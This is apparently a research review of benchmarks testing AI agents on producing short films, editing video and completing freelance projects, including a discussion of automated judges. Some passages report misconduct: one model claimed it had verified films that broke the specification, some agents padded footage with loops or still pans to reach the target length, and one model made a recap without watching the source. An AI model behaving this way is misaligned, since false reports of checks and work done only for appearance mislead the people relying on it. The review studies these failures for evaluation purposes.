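The design of the workflow seems to matter a great deal. The best-controlled evidence is from FilmEval, where six workflows using identical models received human ratings from 2.42 to 4.25. Chen and colleagues concluded that the workflow matters more than the language model. When they put six language models into Dreamina's workflow, the choice of model affected the script and the fit between picture, sound and text, but had little effect on picture quality, sound or stability. However, their comparison of workflows is less well controlled than FilmEval's, because the commercial systems probably use their owners' video generators.

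Better models may need less of this help. In the CaT-Movie experiments, code that tracked clothing raised the weaker planner's accuracy after an outfit change from 34% to 48%, but raised the stronger planner's only from 53% to 55%. An agent could also write such code itself. FilmWorld's record of states is essentially a table, and the agents that built Cursor's browser already kept notes and task lists. The models in *StudioBench* had to devise their own workflow, so their films are more direct evidence of what agents can organise alone.

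A fixed workflow also removes some of the freedom that makes an agent useful. If a generator keeps drawing Hodgson's swine-things as ordinary pigs, FilmWorld can rewrite the prompt three times and keep the best result. It has no step for hiding the creature in shadow or showing the scene through the face of the man who sees it. Mendiboure rewrote his shot list when Seedance produced a better camera angle than the one he had planned. FilmWorld could not have done this because it settles its shot list before any clips exist.

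## Tests in which a general model makes a short film alone

In a test from November 2026, Xu and colleagues gave each of seven general-purpose models a brief, a set of tools and a deadline, and no one intervened during the runs. Unlike in a fixed workflow, the model chose the order of the steps and decided when the work was finished.

### Briefs, tools and instructions

The 160 briefs are based on short videos people had posted on Chinese video sites, nearly all made with AI generators. The briefs are split evenly among eight genres, including stories, advertisements, documentaries and music videos. Each describes a film of one to three minutes. One is for a children's animation in which a reckless bee and a calm ant search for nectar together, and another for an advertisement in which an electric shaver assembles itself from loose parts.

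The models had 33 tools for making pictures, clips, speech and music, rendering graphics from code, and editing, mixing and inspecting files. All the video clips came from one generator, MiniMax-H3, which makes clips of five or eight seconds. Differences between the films therefore came mostly from how the models used the generator. Every model ran in the same scaffold, a stripped-down version of Anthropic's Claude Code, which may have suited the Claude model best.

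Xu and colleagues gave the models no plan for making a film, but did tell them to draw a character sheet before editing pictures of a person, look at the frames after every generation, and check the length and sound before delivery. The models reviewed their clips in 83 to 97% of the runs that produced a film, presumably partly because of these instructions.

The models had to work out the order of the whole production themselves. Most made keyframes before clips, and almost all mixed the sound before delivery. Their other habits varied a lot. Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro wrote a script before its first tool call in 97% of its films, while Gemini 4 Argon did so in 10% and otherwise planned as it went along.

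### What the models delivered

Each model tried each brief once, for a total of 1,120 runs, and 1,063 of them delivered a film. Runs that delivered no film scored zero.

| Model | Films delivered (of 160) | Score (of 100) | Median tool calls | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 156 | 92.2 | 160 | 125 min |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 159 | 92.0 | 140 | 79 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 160 | 88.8 | 127 | 56 min |
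| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 156 | 88.3 | 150 | 81 min |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 160 | 86.9 | 54 | 47 min |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 152 | 83.9 | 97 | 79 min |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 120 | 63.4 | 76 | 66 min |

Most current models reliably finish films of this length. The first six models delivered 98% of their films, and technical interruptions or the time limit caused 13 of their 17 failures. The exception is MiMo v2.6 Pro, which ended its session normally in 36 runs without delivering anything, typically after writing in its last message that it was about to do the final mix. The films it delivered average about 85 points, so its low score comes mainly from stopping early.

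Good results did not require the most expensive model. Excluding video generation, the median cost per film was $8.80 with Opus 5.5, $2.86 with Gemini 4 Argon and $0.75 with Doubao.

The models also did nearly everything the briefs explicitly asked for. Xu and colleagues split the briefs into 1,686 requirements, such as a wide-screen picture, a particular landmark or a closing caption. The average film met 98.1% of its requirements, and 81% of films met all of them. The films differed much more in craft, especially in picture clarity, the shape of bodies and objects, and the quality of movement.

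Dialogue was the hardest genre, averaging 81.7 across all seven models, and stories averaged 82.8. A feature film depends heavily on both. But Opus 5.5 scored above 95 in both genres, so they aren't necessarily hard for the best models.

### What a score of 92 means

The score is mainly a count of defects. An automated judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, goes through each film twice and answers 73 questions, such as whether a speaker's mouth stays still or music drowns out the words. A film loses 1 point for an ordinary defect that occurs once, 1.5 if it occurs several times, and 2 if it affects more than 30% of the film. It loses 0.25 for a minor defect.

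The questions cover 12 measures of craft. The film gets 1, 0.5 or 0 on each measure, depending on its total penalty, and some serious defects automatically give it a 0. A thirteenth measure is the share of requirements the film met. The final score combines four groups of measures (sound, picture, how well sound and picture match, and meaning), with weights that depend on the genre.

This scoring method can be lenient about faults that would ruin a film for an audience. An otherwise flawless film whose hero turns into a visibly different person halfway through would get 0 for consistency between shots. But that is only one of four equally weighted picture measures, and picture counts for 25% of the total score. The film would lose 6.25 points and score 93.75, more than Opus 5.5's average.

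Xu and colleagues measured properties of the original videos, such as loudness and cutting rate, but didn't score those videos on the same scale, so a score of 92 doesn't mean that a film is 92% as good as a person's.

For 116 of the briefs, three trained raters scored every film on the same 13 measures, and their scores were somewhat lower than the automated judge's. Opus 5.5 averaged 88.0 from the raters and 92.8 from the judge. Across all seven models, the judge's scores were 5.6 points higher on average, but they put the models in the same order as the raters' scores did. Xu and colleagues had used 27 of these briefs to set the scoring thresholds, so the check was not fully independent.

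The judge is less reliable about individual films. When it compared two films made from the same brief, it preferred the same one as the trained raters 72% of the time, excluding ties. One rater agreed with the other two about as often (74%).

### How a workflow graph works

The scores can't show how a film came to be good or bad. For that, Xu and colleagues use the workflow graph, the map of file dependencies described earlier. A made-up production with two scenes could look like this:

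| Call | What the agent does | Uses files from | Ends up in the film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draws the sailor | None | Yes |
| 2 | Makes a keyframe of him on deck | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Makes a keyframe of him in a tavern | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | Generates the deck clip | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | Generates the tavern clip | 3 | No |
| 6 | Looks at frames from the tavern clip | 5 | Only a check |
| 7 | Generates the tavern clip again | 3 | Yes |
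| 8 | Trims the new clip | 7 | Yes |
| 9 | Joins the two scenes | 4 and 8 | Yes |
| 10 | Composes music | None | Yes |
| 11 | Mixes the music into the film | 9 and 10 | Yes |
| 12 | Delivers the film | 11 | Delivery |

The longest chain runs through calls 1, 3, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12, so this graph has a depth of seven. Nine of the ten calls that produced material contributed to the film, so the agent kept 90% of its material.

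The graph records files but not the agent's reasons, so it can't show directly that the agent repeated the tavern clip because of what it saw in call 6. Xu and colleagues infer that a check led to a retry when the checked file doesn't reach the film and a later call to the same tool writes a new version that does. If the agent looks at a clip and keeps it, the graph is the same whether the clip was good or the agent missed a fault.

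### Keeping characters and sound consistent

Xu and colleagues identify three weaknesses that keep the models from reliably making good films. One is that details get lost between stages of the work. By their measure, characters didn't stay consistent in 19.1% of films, ranging from 10.9% for Opus 5.5 to 27.5% for Doubao. Sound and picture didn't fully match in 32.9% of films, and this rate varied less between models.

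These rates are rough, and the true ones could be quite different. They include every film that fell short of the top level, so some of the faults may be slight. The automated judge is also particularly weak on these measures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the human raters was only 0.14 on consistency between shots and 0.10 on lip sync. Agreement between two raters was also low, at 0.21 and 0.24.

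### Faults that produce no error message

The second weakness is that the models often missed faults when a tool had apparently worked, though they recovered from 80 to 90% of the errors that a tool reported. Research on other kinds of agents has found the same problem.

The clearest case is the four silent films by MiMo described earlier, in which the agent set the volume to zero in the final mix. All four were music videos or films from briefs built around sound. A likely cause is that the agent confused the units of its two mixing tools. One takes a change in volume in decibels, so zero leaves the sound as it is, while the other multiplies the volume by a number, so zero removes the sound.

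The agent also had a speech transcriber and a tool that finds the beat in music. Either could have exposed the fault, but the agent never ran them on the finished soundtrack.

Few films were silent, but the weaker ones often had faults that the agent had missed. Xu and colleagues took 142 briefs for which the best and worst films scored at least ten points apart. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash read the records of both productions and name up to three main faults in the worse film, which produced a total of 415 faults. In 57.8% of cases, the agent had run a relevant check but still missed the fault, and in 33.5% it had never checked. In only 7.2% of cases, the agent noticed the fault but left it in the film. The researchers examined 79 of the faults by hand and agreed with the analysis every time.

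In the AI Village, by contrast, the agents caught real faults in their videos after a staff member complained about quality. If the breakdown of the 415 faults is about right, an instruction to check everything would have helped with only about a third of them. For most of the rest, the agent would have needed to perceive images and sound more accurately or to ask a more specific question about the clip. However, the analysis covers only the worst films and relies on the automated judge to find the faults.

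### Letting the tool set the pace

The third weakness is that the models often accept whatever a tool produces without considering its effect on the film. In 42.1% of films, at least half the shots lasted almost exactly five or eight seconds, the two lengths the generator offers. The share was 25.6% for Opus 5.5 and 59.4% for Doubao.

The people who made the original videos cut much faster, at a median of 12 cuts a minute, compared with medians of 1.3 to 7.3 for the models. Most of the originals also consist of AI-generated clips, so using a generator doesn't require slow cutting. Slow cutting can suit a film, but shot lengths that keep matching the generator's settings suggest that the models didn't choose them.

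The rules also allowed models to revise a film after delivering it, and some did so more often than others. Opus 5.5 delivered more than one version in 77% of its successful runs, DeepSeek in 29%, and GPT-6 Astra and Doubao in none. The other models may have revised their films before first delivering them, so they didn't necessarily revise less than Opus 5.5.

### Whether more work makes a better film

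Extra tool calls by themselves seem to help very little. When a model made more calls than usual, its film scored only slightly better. The correlation over the 1,120 runs was +0.13, so the number of calls accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores.

Models that kept more of their material tended to make worse films (a correlation of −0.64), while those with deeper workflow graphs tended to make better ones (+0.75). Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that better models explore more alternatives and select among them.

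That may be right, but it rests on only seven models, and neither correlation is quite statistically significant by the usual standard. Doubao and MiMo, which have the shallowest graphs and discard the least, account for much of the pattern. Among the others, DeepSeek discarded the most and came only fourth. Gemini and Qwen had equally deep graphs and kept almost the same share of their material, yet they finished eight points apart.

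Even if models that discard more clips do make better films, discarding may not be the cause. The ability to recognise a bad clip would lead a model to do both. Telling Doubao to discard a quarter of its clips wouldn't help much if it can't tell which clips are bad. A proper test would compare films the same model made from single takes with films it made after generating two takes of every shot.

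### Films rendered from code

*VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents an hour each to make a film without a video generator. The agents had to write programs that draw every frame and produce the music and sound effects, and could use an AI generator only for speech. The 239 tasks are for films of between 8 seconds and 15 minutes, mostly lessons, explanations, charts, games and animations. Only 15 are stories or comedies, partly because the researchers preferred tasks they could check.

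Claude Opus 5.5 delivered all 239 films and met every core requirement in 76.3% of them. GPT-6 Astra did so in 74.5%, and the weakest agent in 26.6%. These rates are much lower than the 98.1% in the tests by Xu and colleagues, mainly because a film that fails one core check out of dozens counts as a failure here. The 98.1% is a share of individual checks, and by that measure Opus 5.5 scored 97.3%.

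The agents lost 224 films, three quarters of them through poor use of time. They polished parts of the film and started the final render too late, used a method that was too slow, or never started the render. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had finished a film and checked it twice, but it re-encoded the film a minute before the deadline and ended up with a broken file. Opus 5.5 first made a complete film and then worked only on copies, and it typically finished 24 minutes early. An agent working for several days would benefit from doing the same.

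With more time, agents delivered more films but not better ones. Diao and colleagues gave three of the weaker agents between 15 minutes and two hours for the same 20 tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash delivered no films when given 15 minutes and 16 films when given two hours. The average quality of the delivered films barely changed beyond half an hour for any of the three agents. The best agents might make better use of extra time, and two hours is much shorter than a multi-day production.

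### Looking more and looking better

In 95% of the runs, the agents looked at frames from their own films. Agents that looked more did not tend to make better films, with a correlation of −0.07 across the nine agents. GPT-6 Astra looked at a median of three images per film and had the highest quality score, while DeepSeek looked at 35 and came fifth.

This doesn't show that looking at images is useless. A weaker model may need to look more because it makes more mistakes. Within single models, the results were mixed. Films by Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 3.27 out of 5 when it hadn't looked at any images and 4.24 when it had looked at 40 or more, but GPT-5.6 Sol's scores hardly changed. The difficulty of the task could also affect both how much a model looks and how well its film scores.

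An agent's report that it has checked a film isn't reliable. GPT-6 Astra delivered 14 playable films that broke the technical specification, for example by having the wrong length or frame rate. For 10 of them, it still wrote in its final report that it had verified the work.

*VibeVideoAgent* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, suggests that the kind of checking matters. The agents made the same 239 films, and a separate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, watched and listened to the drafts. The agent starts by listing the requirements, each with an exact quotation from the brief, and tests the riskiest one on a short preview. It then asks narrow questions, such as whether a marker is visible when the narrator says "peak". The software accepts a yes to this question only if it cites evidence from both picture and sound. After a repair, the agent compares the new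 version with the old one. An ordinary program measures silence, loudness and frozen frames.

The average quality score rose from 4.03 to 4.43 out of 5 for Claude Opus 5.5, from 4.03 to 4.27 for GPT-6 Astra, and from 3.97 to 4.10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The largest gains were in sound.

Part of this improvement may be an artifact of the judging. The scores are averages from two automated judges, and one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had also advised the agents during production. Opus 5.5's score from the other judge, Gemini 4 Argon, still rose by 0.33. The published averages imply that Argon's score barely changed for Astra and fell slightly for Sonnet. The evidence that structured checking improves quality is therefore fairly good for Opus 5.5 and weak for the other two models.

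A model must also fix the faults it finds. After a failed check, Opus 5.5 changed its code 77% of the time, and 58% of its before-and-after comparisons showed that the fault was gone. Sonnet often rewrote whole programs to fix one fault and lost details that had been right, so it met fewer of the detailed requirements than before.

The automated judges miss some faults too. Diao and colleagues delayed the sound in 15 finished films by 0.5 or 1.5 seconds. Argon's reports never mentioned the delay and often praised the synchronisation. The judges also gave normal scores to pairs in which human viewers had marked both films as bad. An agent that used such a model as its only reviewer could get a good report on a film that viewers would consider bad.

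### From two minutes to a hundred

To estimate figures for a 100-minute feature, the table multiplies the median figures from the tests by Xu and colleagues by 50. This assumes that their films typically last two minutes and that the main character appears in two thirds of the clips.

| | Two-minute film | 100-minute film |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-second clips in the film | 15 | 750 |
| Tool calls | 121 | About 6,000 |
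| Links between files | 131 | About 6,500 |
| Running time | 47 to 125 minutes | 39 to 104 hours |
| Clips that show the main character | 10 | 500 |
| Pairs of those clips that should match | 45 | 124,750 |

At the same pace, a feature would take roughly two to four days and 30 times as many tool calls as the test allowed. Every new clip has to match all the earlier ones, so the number of pairs of clips to compare grows much faster than the film's length. Shared reference pictures, like FilmWorld's, avoid most of these comparisons, but they can't record who knows a secret in scene 40 or why two characters have stopped speaking.

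The agent would also have to work from notes and summaries, which these short productions probably didn't require. Opus 5.5 read 6.39 million tokens in its median run, or about 40,000 for each tool call. A history 50 times as long would no longer fit in a million-token context window.

The scores can't be applied to longer films. One malformed hand in a two-minute film lowers its score for bodies and objects from 1 to 0.5. A 100-minute feature with malformed hands at the same rate would contain 50 of them and score 0.

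Multiplying probabilities is no more reliable. Opus 5.5 kept its characters consistent in 89% of its films. If a feature were 50 such films in a row, each with an independent 11% risk of drift, only about one feature in 320 would avoid it. That estimate could be far too low, because faults tend to cluster in the same films. If Opus 5.5's errors in the tests by Diao and colleagues had been independent and occurred at the same overall rate, about 28% of its films would have failed no core check, but 76% did. The estimate could also be too high, because it ignores changes in the characters between one two-minute stretch and the next.

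Tests on longer works are more informative than either calculation. *VAHBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave agents five briefs for short drama series with total lengths of 3, 6, 10, 20 and 30 minutes. It tested 48 combinations of scaffold and language model once on each brief. Most of the scaffolds were general-purpose and had no set workflow for films, while some had their own film-making routines.

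Their measure of completeness, which runs from 0.05 to 1, gives no credit for footage that an agent has looped, frozen or left blank. For an episode with a target length T, a delivered length d and g seconds of genuine footage (no more than T), the error is:

e = 1 − g / (d + T − g)

If an agent delivers 40 seconds of good footage for a 60-second episode, the error is 0.33 and the episode scores 0.42. If it pads the episode to 59 seconds with repeated footage, the error rises to 0.49 and the score falls to 0.32.

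Average completeness fell from 0.65 on the 3-minute series to 0.28 on the 30-minute one, and 47 of the 48 combinations did worse on the longer series. Some agents took shortcuts that could produce files of about the right length without making the series. Hermes, a general-purpose scaffold running the model GLM-5.2, scored a perfect 1.00 on the shortest series and 0.34 on the longest, where it planned to loop or stretch 62 of its 97 clips. Another agent considered its budget and then panned across still images instead of generating enough video.

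The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, held up much better. It planned 180 clips for the 30-minute series and scored 0.89 for completeness. Its overall score, which also covers basic quality, was higher on the longest series than on the shortest (55.5 against 45.2 out of 100). So greater length doesn't make every agent do worse, at least up to half an hour.

GPT-5.6's completeness score depended heavily on the scaffold. Averaged over the five series, it was 0.73 in Claude Code but 0.05 in Codex, which the model's own developer makes. The gap is so wide that the way Zhang and colleagues set up Codex may account for some of it.

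The five series also have different stories and casts, so length isn't the only difference between them. Stronger models have come out since. But the 30-minute series is still far from a feature. It consists of six five-minute episodes, and the test measures missing footage and basic defects, not whether the sixth episode makes sense after the first.

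## Agents' work judged against that of paid professionals

The films in the tests by Xu and colleagues met 98.1% of their written requirements, but nobody scored them against films professionals made from the same briefs. Two other benchmarks include that kind of comparison, AgenticVBench for film editing and the Remote Labor Index for complete freelance projects, including videos, animations and games. Agents did far worse than people in both, although the latest results are from May and July 2026 and AI companies have released stronger models since.

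### Editing tasks designed by professionals

*AgenticVBench* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws its 100 tasks from the daily work of 20 experts, who had an average of six years' experience. Nine of them worked at companies that make video AI. The experts described jobs they do, and the researchers kept four kinds whose results they could check. Each task would take a person between half an hour and a week.

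| Family | Tasks | The job | Best agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 18 | Choose the clip that matches each shot in a storyboard | 38% | 81% |
| Repair | 18 | Find and fix a defect in a finished video | 30% | 88% |
| Sequencing | 28 | Put 7 to 20 shuffled clips back in order | 29% | 90% |
| Repurpose | 36 | Turn a long video into a trailer, recap or other short | 30% | 95% |

The best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, averaged 31.0% over the four families, and people averaged 88.5%. These scores come from the benchmark's front page, which ameddserM (2026) reposted in *The first benchmark to test AI agent's video editing capability*.

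The percentages don't mean the same thing in each family. In Assembly, the agent chooses between three clips for each shot. One comes from the original film, and the other two are AI-made variants that differ from it in one respect, such as the camera angle. If r is the share of shots for which the agent chooses correctly and k is the number of clips per shot, then:

score = (r − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

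Guessing scores 0 on average. With three clips per shot, a score of 38% means the agent chose correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 87% for people.

The Sequencing score is harsher because it is the product of three measures of how well the clips are ordered, so an agent that got 0.7 on all three would score only 0.34. For Repurpose, human graders answer about 30 yes-or-no questions on each video's picture, story and sound, and a program checks the video's format.

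The people were mostly film students, although the front page calls them "human experts", and none of the 20 professionals took part. Three students independently did each task in a sample from all four families, and the middle of their three scores counted. Experienced editors might have done better still.

The agents, however, had only 30 minutes and 200 turns per task. Cao and colleagues mention no such limit for the students, who worked in ordinary editing software. The job can take a person a week, so the time limit may account for part of the gap.

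### What the editing agents got wrong

The time limit probably mattered most in Repurpose, where the source videos run up to three hours. Cao and colleagues attribute 83% of the failures they classified in this family to information lost in a long context. Agents often used up their allowance transcribing the whole source or looking through thumbnails, and never started the edit.

In Repair, the agent usually delivered a playable video but edited the wrong part. Its guess at where the defect began was typically off by 15 to more than 100 seconds. When Cao and colleagues told the five best combinations of model and scaffold exactly where each defect was, the average score rose by only 13 points, because the agents still had to restore colour, sharpness or sound with tools they used poorly.

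Similar experiments exposed weaknesses in the other families. Giving the agents a written account of the story raised Sequencing scores by 22 points, so they had trouble working out the story from the clips. In Assembly, removing the written description of each shot cut the average score by 27 points, but removing the camera movement cut it by only one point. Human editors treat framing, angle, lens and movement as the main things to match, so an agent that ignores them can find a shot of the right subject and still choose the wrong take.

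The agents could also reason well about footage. In one Repair task, someone had swapped two stretches of a Formula 1 broadcast, and the pictures alone looked normal. Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed the commentary, noticed that the lap counter and the order of the drivers jumped backwards, and put the stretches back in order. It could rely on laps only going up, but a drama rarely offers such a definite rule.

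### The same model in different scaffolds

GPT-5.5's score for Assembly depended heavily on its scaffold. It scored 38% in Codex and 37% in the open-source OpenCode, but 18% in OpenClaw, which is also open source. OpenClaw sends pictures to a separate vision model, so GPT-5.5 had to choose between nearly identical clips from descriptions. But OpenClaw also gave the best score for Sequencing, perhaps because descriptions are enough to follow a story and leave the model more room to think about it.

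Codex's overall lead over OpenCode, 31.0% to 27.4%, is within the published margins of error of about four points. Codex did well here, but GPT-5.6 almost completely failed in it in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so a scaffold that works well for editing may not work well for generating a series from scratch.

No results for newer models seem to have come out by early December 2026. The 31% is for GPT-5.5 with half an hour per task, and GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 might do much better with a day per task.

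### Whether a client would accept the work

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 real projects, mostly by paying freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork for samples of past work. Each project has a brief, the files needed to do the job, and the version a professional delivered. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9, and the median price was $200. The projects come from 23 categories, including video, animation, audio, architecture and game development.

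In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) consider these projects more realistic than tasks that experts invent for a test, but note that the briefs are unusually tidy. The agent gets everything it needs at the start and can't ask the client questions, and no project requires teamwork. This matters less for a film made without human help, because the agent would also have only a brief.

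Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's work is worse, to the point that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the second standard and is also better overall.

The majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive the second or third verdict.

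The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the agents' work fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents deliver more complex work. The judges spent only about 11 minutes on each project, which may be too little to find every fault. Seeing the professional's version could make the judges stricter than real clients, who normally see only the work they paid for.

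### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The best automation rate has risen quickly from a low base. In the table, the number of accepted projects follows from the published percentages.

| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects accepted, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
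| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Many reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this first figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to Fable 5 before the evaluation was finished. A rate of 16.1% on 218 projects means that 35 were accepted. The other 22 of the 240 projects were spread evenly over fields and levels of difficulty, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). If Fable 5 had failed all 22, its rate would still have been 14.6%. The current 15.8% matches 38 successes in 240, so the evaluators probably assessed the remaining projects later and accepted three of them.

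In June, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, a co-author of the original paper, said she did not expect agents to improve quickly, as reported in 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026), but the best rate nearly quadrupled within weeks.

Some of the increase may come from a better set-up. The first agents had one hour per project and little professional software, Brand and Burnham report. By July, agents had far more to work with, as described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*:

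- up to 24 hours per project
- a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, including Blender for 3D work, Kdenlive for video and Audacity for sound
- a powerful graphics processor for tasks that needed one
- a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more
- a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back

But the evaluators had already given agents much more time and software when they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still reached only 3.75%. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code in July, so the difference between their rates comes mostly from the models, although Fable 5's larger budget may have helped.

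Neither the paper nor the July results include separate rates for video, animation, audio or games. Mazeika and colleagues describe the early successes, which were mostly creative. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, joined voice-overs to music, and designed logos and advertisements. These are all fairly small jobs in one medium. The failures included web games that ran but looked amateurish, and an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

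Fable 5 ranks first on the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. No later results seem to have come out by early December 2026, so none of the models in the November tests by Xu and colleagues has an RLI rate.

### A 60-second advertisement

One of the projects is an animated advertisement for Skyline Tree Services. The client wanted about 60 seconds of flat, two-dimensional animation to explain how the company cares for trees and to build trust in the brand. The only file supplied was a recording of the voice-over.

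This is easier than making a film of the same length with dialogue. The recording provides the script, the speech and the pace, much as the song did in Snider's music videos. Nobody has to act, and an agent can draw flat shapes with code, which lets it keep a character's appearance the same without a video generator. The agent mainly has to decide what to show during each sentence, draw it well and make the movement fit the voice.

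In the July set-up, the work goes through these steps:

1. A worker agent receives the brief and the recording, makes the animation and exports a video.
2. A critic agent opens the video, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief, as a demanding client would.
3. The worker revises the video in response to the criticism.
4. The two repeat this until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out.
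5. Three people compare the result with the professional's advertisement.

The Center for AI Safety added the critic because worker agents tend to overrate their own output and seldom examine it critically. The center reports that the loop improves the work and allows extra spending to produce better results, but it gives no figures for the size of the effect.

The three newer models produced better pictures, smoother movement and a closer match with the voice than earlier ones. Even so, a client would not have accepted Fable 5's version. The Center for AI Safety publishes frames from all the versions but not the judges' reasons, and frames can't show whether the movement looked professional or whether the advertisement would make anyone trust the company.

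The critic has a similar problem if it relies on screenshots. It is also a language model with much the same weaknesses as the worker, so it may approve work for the same reasons the worker treated it as finished.

### Why the automated judge was too generous

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an agent that opens the AI's and the professional's versions of a project in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers calibrated this judge on work from four older entrants (Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max), adjusting a single threshold until it accepted about the same share as people had, 3.3%. They then gave it work from two newer models.

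| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older entrants combined | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

The automated judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, while people accepted 15. People therefore rejected at least 28 of the projects that the automated judge accepted.

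The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging this work properly takes the same skills that agents lack. A judge has to operate professional software and inspect the work as a client would. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the model in 3D software and look at its shape.

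Adjusting the judge to match the number of projects people accepted probably made the problem worse. People had accepted only 32 projects from the four older entrants combined, and the judge could match that total without accepting the same 32. If older models' bad work usually looked bad, a judge that went mainly by appearance could reject nearly all of it. Newer models make more work that looks finished but has hidden faults, and the same threshold lets it through.

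The judge still ranked models much as humans did, with a correlation of 0.90, because better models tend to produce work that both looks better and is better. So an automated judge can be useful for choosing a model but a poor guide to whether a client would accept the model's work. The automated judge in *StudioBench* showed the same pattern. An agent making a film alone has to decide whether that film is good enough to deliver, and a reliable ranking of models doesn't help with that.

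### Why longer projects were not harder

The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took the professionals and found that agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours increased. It therefore decided against summarising the results as a time horizon, which assumes that longer tasks are harder.

According to the paper, the kind of work matters more than the hours it takes. Transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a real-time game may be quick for a skilled person, but current agents can't do either reliably. They can finish some digital art and programming tasks in minutes when a person would need hours.

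How professionals spend their hours probably matters too. Brand and Burnham concluded from the ten public projects that the multimedia ones take long because they involve a lot of fiddly detail. One freelancer reported 60 hours for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of its features. Much of that was probably manual work that a program can do quickly, and the second animation doesn't depend much on the first. An arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" took only 30 hours, but someone has to hear what is in the recording before writing any notes.

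The evidence that success rates stay flat as projects get longer isn't very strong. People accepted only 15 to 38 projects from each model, so each group of projects contained few successes, and a moderate decline could be hard to see. The professionals also reported their own hours. Brand and Burnham think these figures are fairly realistic because they match the prices, but some may be well off. Longer projects may also come from different fields than shorter ones, which would mix the effects of length and field.

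The result is mildly encouraging for long productions because it suggests that 50 hours of human work is not a barrier in itself. But it doesn't extend to a feature film. The longest projects in the index took somewhat more than 100 hours, while the crew of *Hell Grind* worked at least 1,680, even at eight hours a day. A feature's scenes also depend on each other much more than five product animations do.

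### Meeting the requirements without matching a professional

A client accepts or rejects a project as a whole, so an agent can score high on individual requirements and still have a low automation rate. If a client cares about 30 things and an agent has an independent 94% chance of getting each one right, it will get all 30 right in about 16% of projects. But this can't be the whole explanation, because most of the films in the tests by Xu and colleagues met every written requirement.

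Much of the rest comes from unwritten standards. Mazeika and colleagues first tried judging each project with a detailed checklist, but gave it up because work could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, along with realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but closer inspection showed that the prongs holding the stone had a crude, rounded design. A jeweller would notice this at once, but few clients would think to mention prongs in a brief.

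Agents can also satisfy a requirement without doing the work behind it. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture is one example. Another comes from the Repurpose tasks, in which an agent had to make a 60-second recap of *KNEAD*, a short comedy. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the narration from the brief alone, cut four clips from fixed points in the film, and made the music by combining three plain tones. The recap had the right length, format, voice-over and title card. The model never looked at a frame of the film, yet Cao and colleagues report that this was the highest-scoring Repurpose run in their tests. Even human graders using an expert-written checklist couldn't reliably distinguish an edit based on the film from one based on its description.

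In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested agents on tasks that their colleagues do regularly, including graphic design, and applied the standards they expect of human work. The best agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Both are newer than any model on the Remote Labor Index, and their score is far below the 98.1% for short films. The tasks are different, but their score is probably lower partly because Epoch's staff knew what they wanted in much more detail than a short brief contains.

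A film director makes many such demands without stating them in advance. The brief for a feature might ask for a frightening scene in a cellar, and an agent could deliver a dark room, a creaking stair and a scream, on time and in the right order. But whether the scene is frightening depends on how long the shot holds before the door opens, which a professional editor would adjust while watching the scene.

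## What time-horizon benchmarks say about long projects

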